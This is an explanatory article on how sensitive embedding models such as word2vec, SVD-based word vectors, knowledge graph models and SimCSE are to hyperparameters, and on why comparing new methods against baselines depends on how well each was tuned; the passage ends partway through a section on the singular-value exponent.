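# Hyperparameter sensitivity in embedding models and the comparison of methods against tuned baselines

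## What are embedding models, and what does it mean to tune one?

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents something such as a word, a place in a database, a song, a photograph, or a paragraph. An embedding model is a program that computes these vectors from data. A good model places related things close together, or at least gives them a high score when a formula combines their vectors. The usual ways to compare two vectors are the dot product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one.

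Words are the best-known case. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) give the example of taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman". The word nearest to the result is "queen". Programs for translation or question answering can start from such vectors instead of treating every word as an unrelated symbol.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). An embedding model of such a graph gives every entity and relation a vector, and a scoring function turns the three vectors of a possible triple into a number that is higher when the triple is more likely to be true. TransE, a model from 2013, adds the relation's vector to the subject's, and the score is the negative of the distance between that sum and the object's vector. If Paris is (1,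 2), "capital of" is (2, −1) and France is (3, 1), the sum equals France's vector and the triple scores 0, the maximum. With Spain at (3, 4) as the object instead, the triple would score −3. The scores are used to fill gaps in the graph by ranking every entity as a candidate for a missing subject or object.

An algorithm built to embed words can also embed songs for recommendation, by treating each listening session as a sentence and each song as a word. In *Word2vec applied to Recommendation*, Caselles-Dupré, Lesaint and Royo-Letelier (2018) did this with 100,000 sessions from the streaming service Deezer, among other data, and predicted a listener's next song by looking up the songs nearest to the last one played.

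A new photograph or paragraph has no stored vector to look up, so a neural network called an encoder computes one from the pixels or words. A search engine can embed all its documents in advance, embed each query as it arrives, and return the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's. The same method can find other photographs of the bird in a picture.

### Skip-gram with negative sampling

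Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) is the main method in word2vec, a program that Mikolov's group at Google released in 2013. Newer text encoders have since replaced it for most language work, but SGNS is still a good running example because it can be described in a page and researchers have studied its settings unusually thoroughly.

Training goes through a text word by word. The words within a window around a word w are its contexts c, and every word has two vectors, one for its role as w and one for its role as c. Predicting each context from its word with a proper probability requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, put at 100,000 to 10 million terms. Negative sampling requires less computation because the model only has to judge whether a pair came from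 the text or is a random one. It estimates the probability that the pair came from the text as σ(w·c), where the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, show why the method needs the random pairs. With real pairs alone, training could give every word and every context the same vector, with a dot product of 40 or so. All the probabilities would then be practically 1, and the vectors would be useless. So for each real pair SGNS draws k random contexts c₁ to c_k, the negatives, and minimises this loss:

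loss = −log σ(w·c) − [log σ(−w·c₁) + … + log σ(−w·c_k)]

The first term is small when the real pair has a large dot product, and the others are small when the random pairs' dot products are strongly negative. If the real pair's dot product is 2 and those of two negatives are −1 and 0.5, the three terms are 0.13, 0.31 and 0.97, for a loss of 1.41. Most of that loss comes from the last negative. Gradient descent nudges the vectors in the direction that lowers the loss, so it will mainly push that negative's context away from w.

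Goldberg and Levy wrote in 2014 that "we don't really know" why this produces good word vectors. No theory supplied the right settings either, and people found them by trial and error.

### Parameters, hyperparameters and hidden hyperparameters

The learned parameters are the entries of the vectors. A vocabulary of 189,533 words, with two vectors per word and 500 numbers per vector, has about 190 million of them. A hyperparameter is anything that someone must set before training starts. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes learned parameters as an output of the learning algorithm and hyperparameters as an input.

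SGNS has seven hyperparameters that matter here. The table lists their default values in Gensim (2018), a widely used open-source library, beside the values that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tried.

| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Gensim default | Tried by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector size | Numbers per vector | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Window L | Greatest distance between a word and its context | 5 | 3, 7, 12, 15 |
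| Number of negatives k | Random contexts per real pair | 5 | 5 to 20 |
| Sampling exponent α | How far frequency governs the choice of negatives | 0.75 | −1.4 to 1.4 |
| Subsampling threshold t | Frequency above which occurrences of a word start to drop out | 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Learning rate | Size of each nudge to the vectors | 0.025 | 0.0025 to 0.25 |
| Epochs | Passes over the data | 5 | 10 to 200 |

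In the loss, k is the number of terms in the bracket and the vector size is the length of w and c. The window and the subsampling threshold determine which real pairs (w, c) are used in training. The learning rate and the number of epochs determine how far training reduces the loss.

SGNS draws each negative context with probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power α. If one word is a hundred times as common as another, it turns up as a negative a hundred times as often at α = 1, about 32 times as often at 0.75, and equally often at 0. At −0.5, the rarer word turns up ten times as often.

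Subsampling discards some occurrences of frequent words like "the", which carry little information because they appear near everything. The published formula discards each occurrence of a word with frequency f with probability 1 − √(t/f). Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues recommend a t of about 0.00001, a hundredth of Gensim's default. For a word that makes up one per cent of a text, the recommended value discards 97 per cent of occurrences and Gensim's default discards 68 per cent, so "we used the default settings" can mean quite different things. Gensim's own documentation gives the useful range as 0 to 0.00001, which excludes its default.

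Today, all seven are declared hyperparameters. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) used a much broader definition that included every design choice affecting the result, even if nobody had presented it as a setting. They traced much of word2vec's apparent lead over older methods to such choices. The number of negative samples was clearly marked as tunable, but the word2vec papers mentioned the exponent of 0.75 only in passing, and later users took it for part of the algorithm. Other choices were found mainly in the code.

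The window is an example of the last sort. When the window is set to 5, word2vec draws a size between 1 and 5 at random for each word and uses that many words on each side. An adjacent word is therefore always included, a word two places away is included four fifths of the time, and a word five places away one fifth of the time. The first word2vec paper describes this draw, but the second, which introduced negative sampling, has only a remark in brackets that the size may depend on the centre word. The program also removes very rare and subsampled words before it forms the windows, so a window of 5 can reach well beyond five words of the original text. Levy and colleagues noticed that the subsampling formula in the code also differs from the printed one. At t = 0.00001, for a word that makes up one ten-thousandth of the text, the printed formula discards 68 per cent of occurrences and the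 code discards 58 per cent.

Some choices come after training. For example, a researcher can represent "cat" by its word vector alone or by the sum of its word and context vectors, and can switch between the two without retraining the model.

A hidden hyperparameter can later become one that users can set. In 2018, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues had to modify Gensim to vary α. The library now includes α as a documented option and cites their paper, and more recent versions also let users turn off the random window.

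### Choosing the values

Tuning a model means searching for hyperparameter values that give a good score. Researchers fit the learned parameters on training data, compare settings by their scores on validation data, and report the chosen setting's score on test data. FB15K-237, a standard knowledge graph benchmark, has 272,115 triples for training, 17,535 for validation and 20,466 for testing. The separation matters because a model can fit its training data far better than new data, and because the best score among many configurations on any one set of data is partly due to chance. Where data are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation, in which they split the data into several parts, hold out each part in turn, and average the scores.

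Levy and colleagues measured how much choosing settings on the test data inflated their scores. They first chose the best settings directly on the test data, which gave an upper bound, and then chose settings by two-fold cross-validation. The cross-validated scores were about one percentage point lower on average, so most of the gain from tuning did not come from using the test data.

Tuning takes a lot of computation because scoring each configuration requires training a model with it, and that training is itself an optimisation problem, as Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*. Any search is therefore limited by a tuning budget, measured in configurations, computing time or human effort. It is also limited to a search space, the set of hyperparameters and values it may try.

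Manual tuning, or adjusting settings by hand, was the most common approach in the survey reported in *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022). There are three main types of automatic method.

Grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and trains a model for every combination. The number of combinations is the product of the lists' lengths, so it grows quickly. The lists for the last column of the table give 288,000 combinations, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues put their total at 300,000 models.

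Random search draws each value at random from its range until it reaches a set limit on trials or computing time. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three learning rates, while nine random trials test nine. This helps when the learning rate affects the results and the other setting hardly does. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a review of such methods, rates random search as more effective than grid search in most cases, though it still takes a lot of computation.

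Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to pick a promising configuration, trains the embedding model with that configuration, and updates the statistical model with the new score. It typically needs far fewer trials than the other two methods but must run them largely in sequence, whereas random trials can all run at once.

The methods can also be combined. In *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020) tried about 200 quasi-random configurations (spread more evenly than purely random ones) for most of their knowledge graph models on each dataset, then ran 20 Bayesian trials around the best configuration.

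### How researchers score embeddings

Researchers commonly test word embeddings in two ways. A similarity test uses pairs of words that people have rated for similarity. The score is the correlation between the human ranking of the pairs and the ranking by cosine similarity of their vectors. An analogy test consists of questions such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?", and the score is the share of answers that are exactly right.

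Researchers test a knowledge graph model by hiding one entity in a true triple and having the model rank all the entities as possible answers. Suppose the correct answers to three such questions rank 1st, 4th and 20th. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by each rank, which here is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or 0.43. Hits@10 is the share of correct answers ranked in the top ten, here two out of three, or 67 per cent. Before ranking, researchers usually filter out other answers already known to be true, so that if the question is "which city is in France?" and the test triple has Lyon, a model isn't penalised for putting Paris first. Many papers multiply MRR by 100, so 0.43 appears as 43.

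The hit rate, HR@10, applies the same idea to recommendation. If the ten suggestions include the song the listener actually plays next for one listener in four, HR@10 is 25 per cent. A related measure, NDCG@10, is higher when the right answer is nearer the top of the list. With a single right answer, first place scores 1, third place scores 0.5, and anything below tenth scores 0.

Studies of image embeddings often use Recall@1, the share of queries whose nearest neighbour is correct. If 60 out of 100 bird pictures have a nearest neighbour of the same species, Recall@1 is 60 per cent.

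### What a comparison compares

Each of these scores belongs to a configuration, meaning an algorithm plus a value for each of its hyperparameters, including the hidden ones. Franceschi and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a 2015 experiment by Yogatama and colleagues on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. Carefully tuned logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, reached 91.56 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.58 and 92.22 per cent for two convolutional neural networks that were then the state of the art.

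Suppose an older embedding method, the baseline, scores 30 with its default settings and 36 when tuned, while a new method scores 31 by default and 35 when tuned. Researchers who tune only the new method will report a gain of 5 points. With both methods at their defaults, the gain is 1 point, and with both tuned, the new method scores 1 point lower than the baseline. All three results are correct, but each compares one configuration with another. Every experiment has to use some settings for each method, so the result always depends partly on how, and how thoroughly, each one was tuned.

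## How far does performance fall when one hyperparameter is changed?

The cost of moving one hyperparameter away from its best value depends on what happens to the others. Write h = (h₁, …, hₙ) for a configuration, f(h) for its score on validation data, and h* for the tuned optimum, the configuration with the highest score. If setting i moves to some other value v, there are two losses to measure:

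one-at-a-time drop = f(h*) − f(h* with hᵢ = v)

re-tuned drop = f(h*) − max f(h), taken over all h with hᵢ = v

The one-at-a-time drop is how much performance falls when one hyperparameter is set to a wrong value and the others are left unchanged, while the re-tuned drop is how much it falls when the others are tuned again with that value held fixed.

A made-up example shows how much the effects of two settings, the learning rate and the batch size, can differ. The batch size is the number of training examples the model processes between updates of its vectors.

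| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 35 | 25 |
| Large batch | 26 | 36 |

The tuned optimum, a large batch with a high learning rate, scores 36. Switching to a small batch without changing the learning rate lowers the score to 25, a one-at-a-time drop of 11. Lowering the learning rate as well raises the score to 35, so the re-tuned drop is only 1. How sensitive the model appears to batch size therefore depends on whether the learning rate is re-tuned.

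The re-tuned drop can never be the larger of the two. The configuration "h* with hᵢ = v" is one of the configurations with hᵢ = v, so the best score among them is at least as high as its score, and the drop from f(h*) is no larger. The two drops are equal when changing setting i leaves the best values of the other settings unchanged. This reasoning assumes that the search finds the exact optima. Real searches don't, so published figures may not follow these rules.

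### With the other settings left alone

An older way to make word vectors starts from a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. Each cell holds an association score, which is high when the word and context occur together more often than by chance, and zero when they don't. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then compresses the table by factoring it into three matrices, U, Σ and Vᵀ. Σ holds one number per dimension, called a singular value, and the word vectors are the rows of UΣᵖ. The textbook method uses p = 1. Setting p = 0 leaves the singular values out, and p = 0.5 uses their square roots.

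Levy and colleagues compared the three exponents by their average score on word similarity tests:

| Window | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .612 | .611 | .551 |
| 5 | .616 | .612 | .534 |
| 10 | .584 | .567 | .484 |

The textbook value of the exponent p lowers performance by 6.1 points at a window of 2 and 10.0 points at a window of 10. The other settings were at plain defaults (no subsampling, one negative sample) rather than their tuned values, so these are not strictly one-at-a-time drops. Levy and colleagues add that the gap persisted under other settings, where losses of more than 15 points were not uncommon. Losses this large are surprising because changing p only rescales vectors that have already been computed.

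Batch size gives a cleaner case. In *Knowledge Base Completion*, Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst (2017) studied DistMult, a knowledge graph model that scores triples by multiplying the subject, relation and object vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. On FB15k, which was later cut down to make FB15K-237, they varied the batch size from 16 to 2,048 while keeping the vectors at 512 numbers and using 2,000 negatives per true triple. Larger batches always gave better results, and Hits@10 was 14.2 points higher at 2,048 than at 16.

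In that experiment, Kadlec and colleagues kept the other hyperparameters at the values from the best configuration they found, so 14.2 points is the drop from changing only the batch size. But they had chosen the learning rate of 0.001 in preliminary experiments and did not retune it for each batch size, so some of the drop may come from a learning rate that doesn't suit small batches. Their best batch size was also the largest they tried, so the true optimum could be higher still.

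The steepest fall comes from a text encoder. *SimCSE* (2021) introduced a training method of the same name that pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes the other sentences in the batch away. The loss function divides each cosine similarity by a temperature, τ, before converting the similarities into probabilities, so a small τ magnifies their differences. The scores below are correlations with human ratings of sentence similarity, multiplied by 100, on the validation set of the STS-B benchmark.

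| τ = 0.001 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | Dot product, no temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.9 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 64.0 | 85.9 |

Raising the temperature from its best value, 0.05, to 1 lowers the score by 22.2 points. Doubling it from 0.05 lowers the score by 4.2 points, while dividing it by fifty lowers the score by 1.3. The last column shows the same model trained with the dot product instead of cosine similarity. The dot product beats cosine similarity at four of the five temperatures and loses by 0.3 points at 0.05. Someone who had tried cosine similarity only at 0.1 would have concluded that the dot product was better by nearly four points.

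A temperature of 1 can work well in other methods. *Sentence Embeddings using Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes a related method that adds a contrastive term to an ordinary classification loss. Its embeddings improved as τ rose from 0.1 to 1, and 1 was the best value both on sentence similarity and on a set of classification tasks. A researcher who used SimCSE's temperature for this method, or the reverse, would be starting from a poor value, even though it had been carefully tuned for the other method.

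### With the other settings tuned again

The SimCSE experiments also included a grid search over batch sizes of 64, 128, 256 and 512 and three learning rates. Batch size made little difference as long as the learning rate was adjusted with it. The best size was 64 for two of the six final models and 512 for the other four. This low sensitivity to batch size contradicted earlier work on contrastive learning, which had found large batches necessary. The paper suggests the reason is that SimCSE starts from a pretrained language model, so the result may not carry over to models trained from scratch, such as DistMult.

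Levy and colleagues trained word vectors with every combination of hyperparameter values in a grid, 672 sets of vectors in all, so the best configurations within that grid are known exactly. For each hyperparameter, they compared the best configuration that had one value with the best that had another. This measures how far performance drops when one hyperparameter is changed and the others are re-tuned.

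The number of negative samples, k, affects SGNS and SVD in opposite ways. Setting k to 1 lowers SGNS's scores by 0.5 to 3.3 points on all eight tests, even after re-tuning. SVD has no negative samples, but the equivalent step is to subtract log k from every association score before replacing negative scores with zero. Any k above 1 lowers SVD's scores by 1.7 to 4.6 points on the similarity tests and by 13.9 and 14.9 points on the two analogy tests, and no choice of the other settings on the grid makes up for the loss.

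Other settings hardly matter when the remaining hyperparameters are retuned. Moving SGNS's sampling exponent α from 0.75 back to 1 lowers its score by at most 1.4 points on any of the eight tests, and not at all on three of them. The same change lowers scores by up to 9.2 points for the method that uses the rows of the association table directly as word vectors. The direction of an effect can also depend on the test. Adding the context vectors to the word vectors raises SGNS's score by 2.2 points on one similarity test and lowers it by 7.5 on one analogy test.

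Ruffinelli and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on knowledge graph models, using random search instead of a grid. Besides TransE and DistMult, they trained RESCAL, which represents each relation as a full matrix, ComplEx, which uses complex numbers, and ConvE, which uses a convolutional network. The table shows how many points of validation MRR each model loses on FB15K-237 when a setting can't take the value it has in the best configuration.

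| Setting | RESCAL | TransE | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best MRR* | *36.1* | *31.5* | *35.0* | *35.3* | *34.3* |
| Vector size | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Batch size | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| How negatives are made | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Loss function | 0.9 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Optimiser (variant of gradient descent) | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
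| Random starting vectors | 0.8 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Penalty on large vectors | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Separate relation vectors for each direction | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Weighting that penalty by frequency | 0.5 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

For ComplEx, changing the loss function lowered performance by 3.8 points, while changing any other setting lowered it by 0.3 to 0.5. The best loss function for all five models was cross entropy, which turns the scores of the candidate answers into probabilities that add up to 1 and is lower when the right answer has a higher probability. On the other benchmark, WN18RR, a graph of English words, changing the loss function lowered ComplEx's performance by 3.5 points, and changing any other setting lowered it by 1.0 to 1.5.

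Each figure is the drop in performance when the winning value is replaced by the best alternative, so the drop for a particular bad value could be much larger, even after the other hyperparameters are re-tuned. The same number also recurs within each column, which would be an odd coincidence if vector size, batch size and the penalty each had a separate effect of exactly 0.3 points.

The repeated 0.3 probably comes from a single runner-up. Suppose ComplEx's second-best configuration scored 35.0 and differed from the winner in vector size, batch size, penalty and several other settings. For each of these settings, it would be the best configuration that lacks the winner's value, so each row would show the same 0.3 gap. Ruffinelli and colleagues had to look further down the list only where the runner-up shared the winner's value, as it must have for the loss function. So a 0.3 in the table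 means that some quite different configuration did nearly as well. It doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting, and they warn against reading it that way.

DistMult and ComplEx have nearly the same column because their winning configurations from the quasi-random phase are identical in every listed setting, including the learning rate of 0.14118, presumably because both models went through the same list of trials. The two columns are therefore not fully independent evidence.

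### What a finite search does to the drops

TransE appears to be by far the most sensitive of the five models, with losses of 3.7 to 11.0 points. It also had the smallest search, with 60 configurations compared with about 200 for each of the others. Ruffinelli and colleagues ran 30 configurations for each valid pairing of a loss function with a way of generating negative examples, and TransE allowed only two such pairings while the other models allowed seven. TransE's second-best configuration scored 3.7 points below its best, which suggests that only one of the 60 was anywhere near the best region.

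With so few trials, "all other settings tuned again" describes only a weak search. About half of TransE's configurations would have lacked separate relation vectors for each direction, so the 9.5 in the table is the gap between the winner and the best of some thirty random draws, each with its own learning rate, penalty and number of negatives. Retraining the winner with only that one setting changed might well have lowered performance by less. The measured drop with re-tuning would then be larger than the drop without it, which is impossible if tuning finds the exact optima.

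The error is usually in this direction, because the search has fewer chances to find a good configuration when one value is excluded. But it can also be in the opposite direction. Ruffinelli and colleagues mention a TransE configuration from earlier work that reached a test MRR of 33.3, two points above the best from their own search. Measured from that higher score, some of the true drops could be larger than those in the table.

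Results also vary by chance between training runs. When Ruffinelli and colleagues trained each winning configuration five times on FB15K-237, the standard deviation of the MRR was 0.3 points for RESCAL and 0.1 or less for the other models. The difference between two single RESCAL runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a drop of 0.5 is hard to distinguish from chance. ComplEx's drop of 3.8 points when the loss function is changed is far larger than the chance variation between runs.

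Picking the best of many noisy runs also overstates how well the winning settings perform. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) measured this effect in one kind of language model, using perplexity, where lower is better. Reruns of a standard model with the best settings varied by only about 0.2 points, but on average they were 0.7 points worse than the run that had won the search. Configurations close to the winner, with every setting inside a band about 15 per cent as wide as its full range, were at most 1.2 points worse. More than half of that gap could be due to luck in the winning run. Performance was therefore fairly stable near the best settings, though the paper estimates that a grid search would still have needed orders of magnitude more trials to find an equally good solution.

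Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan (2024), in *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, object to Ruffinelli's drops on other grounds. They argue that a Bayesian search concentrates its trials in promising regions, which biases any estimate of how much each setting matters. The objection is weaker than it seems, because only the last 20 trials for each model were Bayesian, and they varied only numerical settings. Those trials could still matter a little, because Ruffinelli's paper doesn't make clear whether the winners' scores include them. If they do, every drop partly reflects extra tuning that only the winner received.

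### How scores spread over a whole search

Ruffinelli and colleagues plotted the scores of all their quasi-random trials. Every model's scores varied widely on both knowledge graphs, and very few configurations came close to the best results. Performance can still drop only slightly when one hyperparameter is changed and the others are re-tuned, because several quite different configurations perform well, even though far more perform poorly.

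Ranking models by their typical score can also give a different order from ranking them by their best score. On FB15K-237, ConvE had the highest median score across configurations, but its best score was below those of RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx. ConvE would therefore have been a good choice for someone with time for only one random trial.

*Quantifying the Hyperparameter Sensitivity of Neural Networks for Character-level Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Wiemerslage, Gorman and von der Wense, 2024) quantifies this kind of spread. It tests the folk belief that transformers, the design behind current text encoders, are more sensitive to their hyperparameters than LSTMs, an older type of network. The tasks were producing inflected word forms, such as "am" from "be", and predicting a word's pronunciation from its spelling. Neither is an embedding task, but the paper's measures, which distinguish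 two kinds of sensitivity, work for any model.

Performance-based sensitivity concerns how many random configurations do nearly as well as the best. One measure divides the accuracy of the k-th best run by that of the best. With 200 runs per model and language, the 100th-best inflection run reached 98 per cent of the top accuracy for LSTMs and 97 per cent for transformers, while the 150th-best reached 97 and 75 per cent. Another measure is the share of runs within one percentage point of the best, which was 45 per cent for LSTMs and 30 per cent for transformers. Transformers are therefore more sensitive than LSTMs, as is commonly believed, but most of the difference is among the worse half of the configurations, which a search would discard anyway.

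Similarity-based sensitivity concerns whether similar configurations get similar scores. Wiemerslage and colleagues ranked the runs on each hyperparameter, ordered them by average rank, and measured how much accuracy changed from one run to the next. On inflection, the average change was 16 points for LSTMs and 32 for transformers. The changes were about the same when they ordered the runs by batch size alone, so they concluded that transformers are not especially sensitive to batch size.

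The similarity measure is crude, so the performance-based figures are easier to trust. A run with a high learning rate and a small batch can have the same average rank as one with a low learning rate and a large batch, and the two would count as neighbours. In the batch-size version, neighbouring runs differ at random in all their other settings, which would hide any effect of batch size.

### Shares of variance

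Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the spread of scores among the settings. The first-order index of setting i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[f(h) | hᵢ]) / Var(f(h))

The first-order index of a setting hᵢ is found by averaging the scores over all the other settings for each value of hᵢ, then dividing the variance of those averages by the variance of all the scores. Second-order indices give the share of the variance due to interactions between pairs of settings. The total-order index of a setting is its first-order index plus the indices of every interaction it takes part in.

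In the two-by-two example, large batches average 31 and small ones 30. The variance of those two averages is 0.25 and the variance of the four scores is 25.25, so the first-order index of the batch size is 0.01. The first-order index of the learning rate is zero, since both learning rates average 30.5. The remaining 99 per cent of the variance comes from interaction, which gives both hyperparameters a total-order index of about 1. A researcher who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that neither hyperparameter matters, even though getting the combination wrong lowers the score by 10 points or more.

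Lloyd, Liu and Gaunt (2023), in *Assessing the effects of hyperparameters on knowledge graph embedding quality*, applied these indices to three graphs: FB15K-237, WN18RR, and UMLS, a small, dense graph of 135 biomedical concepts. They used the search ranges of Ruffinelli and colleagues and completed 13,450 training runs with a range of models. For each graph, they kept the top 5 per cent of runs, fitted a linear regression to predict MRR from the settings, and calculated the Sobol indices of that regression.

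The rankings differed sharply between graphs. The loss function dominated on UMLS and had the highest total-order index on WN18RR, but had no influence on FB15K-237. The most important setting on FB15K-237 was the patience of the learning-rate schedule, which is how long training waits for an improvement before lowering the learning rate. Vector size also mattered on that graph, but both settings had almost no effect on the other two. The method for choosing the random starting vectors was the only setting in the top three on every graph, while batch size, the optimiser and the penalty stayed below 0.1 on all of them. Across all settings, the correlation between two graphs' first-order indices never exceeded 0.047, and two of the three correlations were negative.

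Lloyd and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in the graphs' structure, such as their size and density, but part of it may come from the method. Their finding that the loss function had zero influence on FB15K-237 is hard to reconcile with the drops of 3.1 and 3.8 points that changing it caused for DistMult and ComplEx on the same graph. Keeping only the top 5 per cent of runs could explain the result. If most runs with a poor loss function fall outside that group, the runs that remain will mostly share a good one, and a setting that hardly varies can explain little of the variance. The index would then be close to zero because the loss function matters so much. Lloyd and colleagues discarded the other 95 per cent to reduce the influence of random failures in training, but most of those runs were probably badly configured, and a study of sensitivity needs to include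 bad configurations.

The reported interactions are also doubtful. A plain linear regression adds up the separate effects of the settings, and the paper mentions no terms for combinations of them. Without such terms, the regression cannot represent the pattern in the two-by-two example, so the second-order indices provide little evidence about whether settings interact in real training. The safest conclusion from the study is that, among runs that are already good, the settings that separate the best from the rest vary from graph to graph.

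### Which claims of sharp sensitivity hold

Batch size matters greatly only when the other settings are fixed. DistMult lost 14.2 points of Hits@10 when only the batch size changed, but Ruffinelli and colleagues found that the same model lost 0.2 points of MRR when they re-tuned the other settings. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the graphs and metrics differ and Ruffinelli's batch sizes started at 128 instead of 16. But the SimCSE grid search, in which the experimenters adjusted the learning rate to each batch size, supports the same conclusion.

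For SimCSE's temperature, the 22-point drop was measured with the other settings fixed. The paper does not describe re-tuning the learning rate at each temperature, so it is unknown how much of the drop this could recover. The SVD exponent has no published re-tuned figure either, but its gap persists across many other settings, so tuning is unlikely to remove it. SVD's loss from k above 1 is the best-supported case because it remained after a complete grid search.

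The loss function matters a great deal for DistMult and ComplEx, even after re-tuning, and very little for ConvE on FB15K-237. It is less certain that cross entropy is always the right choice. Sardina and colleagues contrast Ruffinelli's result with a larger 2022 comparison by Ali and colleagues, covering 21 models and four graphs, in which the best loss function depended on both the model and the graph. That comparison also found DistMult and TransE highly sensitive to their settings on Kinships, a graph of family relationships, and less so on FB15K-237 and WN18RR. TransE's large drops in Ruffinelli's table are weak evidence of sensitivity because they rest on 60 trials and may only reflect a short search.

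How the researchers chose the baseline's hyperparameters determines which of the two drops applies to a published comparison. If they copied a batch size or a temperature from another paper and left everything else at its default, the baseline may score many points lower than it would have after a few more trials at a different learning rate.

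## Why can one setting matter so much?

Many of the settings linked to large measured drops in performance are exponents, or divide a term inside an exponential, so a modest change can make part of the training signal thousands of times stronger or weaker. This arithmetic is easy to check by hand, but it is harder to explain why one value produces better embeddings than another, and many of the published explanations are guesses.

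### The sampling exponent

The exponent α sets how much more often SGNS draws popular songs than rare ones as negatives. When α is below zero, SGNS draws rare songs more often. Each draw pushes the drawn song's context vector away from the vector of the song being trained, so α determines which songs the model is most often trained to distinguish from real neighbours.

The loss also shows where this pushing stops. Write #(w, c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) for the number of pairs that contain w, and P_α(c) for the chance of drawing c as a negative. Over the whole dataset, the term −log σ(w·c) appears #(w, c) times and the term −log σ(−w·c) appears about k·#(w)·P_α(c) times. Setting the derivative with respect to w·c to zero gives the best dot product for the pair:

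w·c = log [#(w, c) / (#(w)·P_α(c))] − log k

Suppose a popular song is 100 times as common as a rare one, but both occur near w equally often. Their targets differ only through P_α(c), and the rare song's target is higher by α × log 100. This difference is 4.61 at α = 1, 3.45 at 0.75, zero at 0, and −2.30 at −0.5. With a high α, a few co-occurrences with a rare item therefore produce a much higher target than the same number with a popular one.

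Levy and colleagues describe this bias towards rare events as a well-known weakness of association scores, and suspect that 0.75 works better than 1 because it reduces the bias. The reduction follows from the formula, but it is their conjecture that the reduction improves the results. The conjecture fits the fact that the method using the raw association table gains the most.

For recommendation, the formula gives a reason to lower α. At α = 0, the target is the logarithm of the probability of c given w, plus a constant, which is close to what is needed to predict the next song. The formula doesn't explain why the best α for music was negative. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues suggest that a negative α trains the model to separate songs by popularity, which helps because songs in one listening session tend to be about equally popular, but they report no separate test of this idea. They also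 recommended songs by the closeness of the songs' own vectors, not by w·c, so the formula applies to their results only indirectly.

### The number of negatives

At α = 1, the first logarithm in the target is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)·P(c))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how often a word and a context occur together relative to chance. A pair that occurs ten times as often as chance would predict has a PMI of log 10, or 2.30. Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) trains the dot product of each word vector and context vector towards PMI − log k, where k is the number of negative samples. Levy and colleagues therefore call it an implicit factorisation of the word-context table that holds these values. The vectors have too few dimensions to match every cell, so their dot products only approximate the table.

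In the table-based methods, the equivalent score is max(PMI − log k, 0), known as shifted positive PMI. Since log 5 is 1.61 and log 15 is 2.71, the pair with a PMI of 2.30 has a score of 0.69 at k = 5 but drops to zero at k = 15, as does every other pair that occurs less than fifteen times as often as chance would predict.

In SGNS, k has a second function, because more negatives give a better estimate of what random pairs look like. The table-based version doesn't get this benefit. SGNS also has no cut-off at zero, and its loss penalises errors on extreme values only lightly. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, but giving it a dot product of −5 adds only 0.007 to the loss each time it comes up as a negative. SVD minimises squared error over all cells with equal weight, whether or not the pair ever occurred. Levy and colleagues repeat an earlier hypothesis that a table full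 of zeros leads SVD to a solution close to all zeros. This would explain why raising k helps SGNS and damages SVD. The zeroing follows from the arithmetic, but its effect on SVD remains a hypothesis.

### The singular-value exponent

SVD's word vectors are the rows of UΣᵖ, so dimension i of U is multiplied by its singular value raised to the power p. Suppose two dimensions have singular values 10 and 1, and two words have the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) in U. The words have the same value on the first dimension and opposite values on the second.

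| p | Word vectors | First dimension's share of squared length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5) | 99% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | (1.58, 0.5) and (1.58, −0.5) | 91% | 0.82 |
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) | 50% | 0 |

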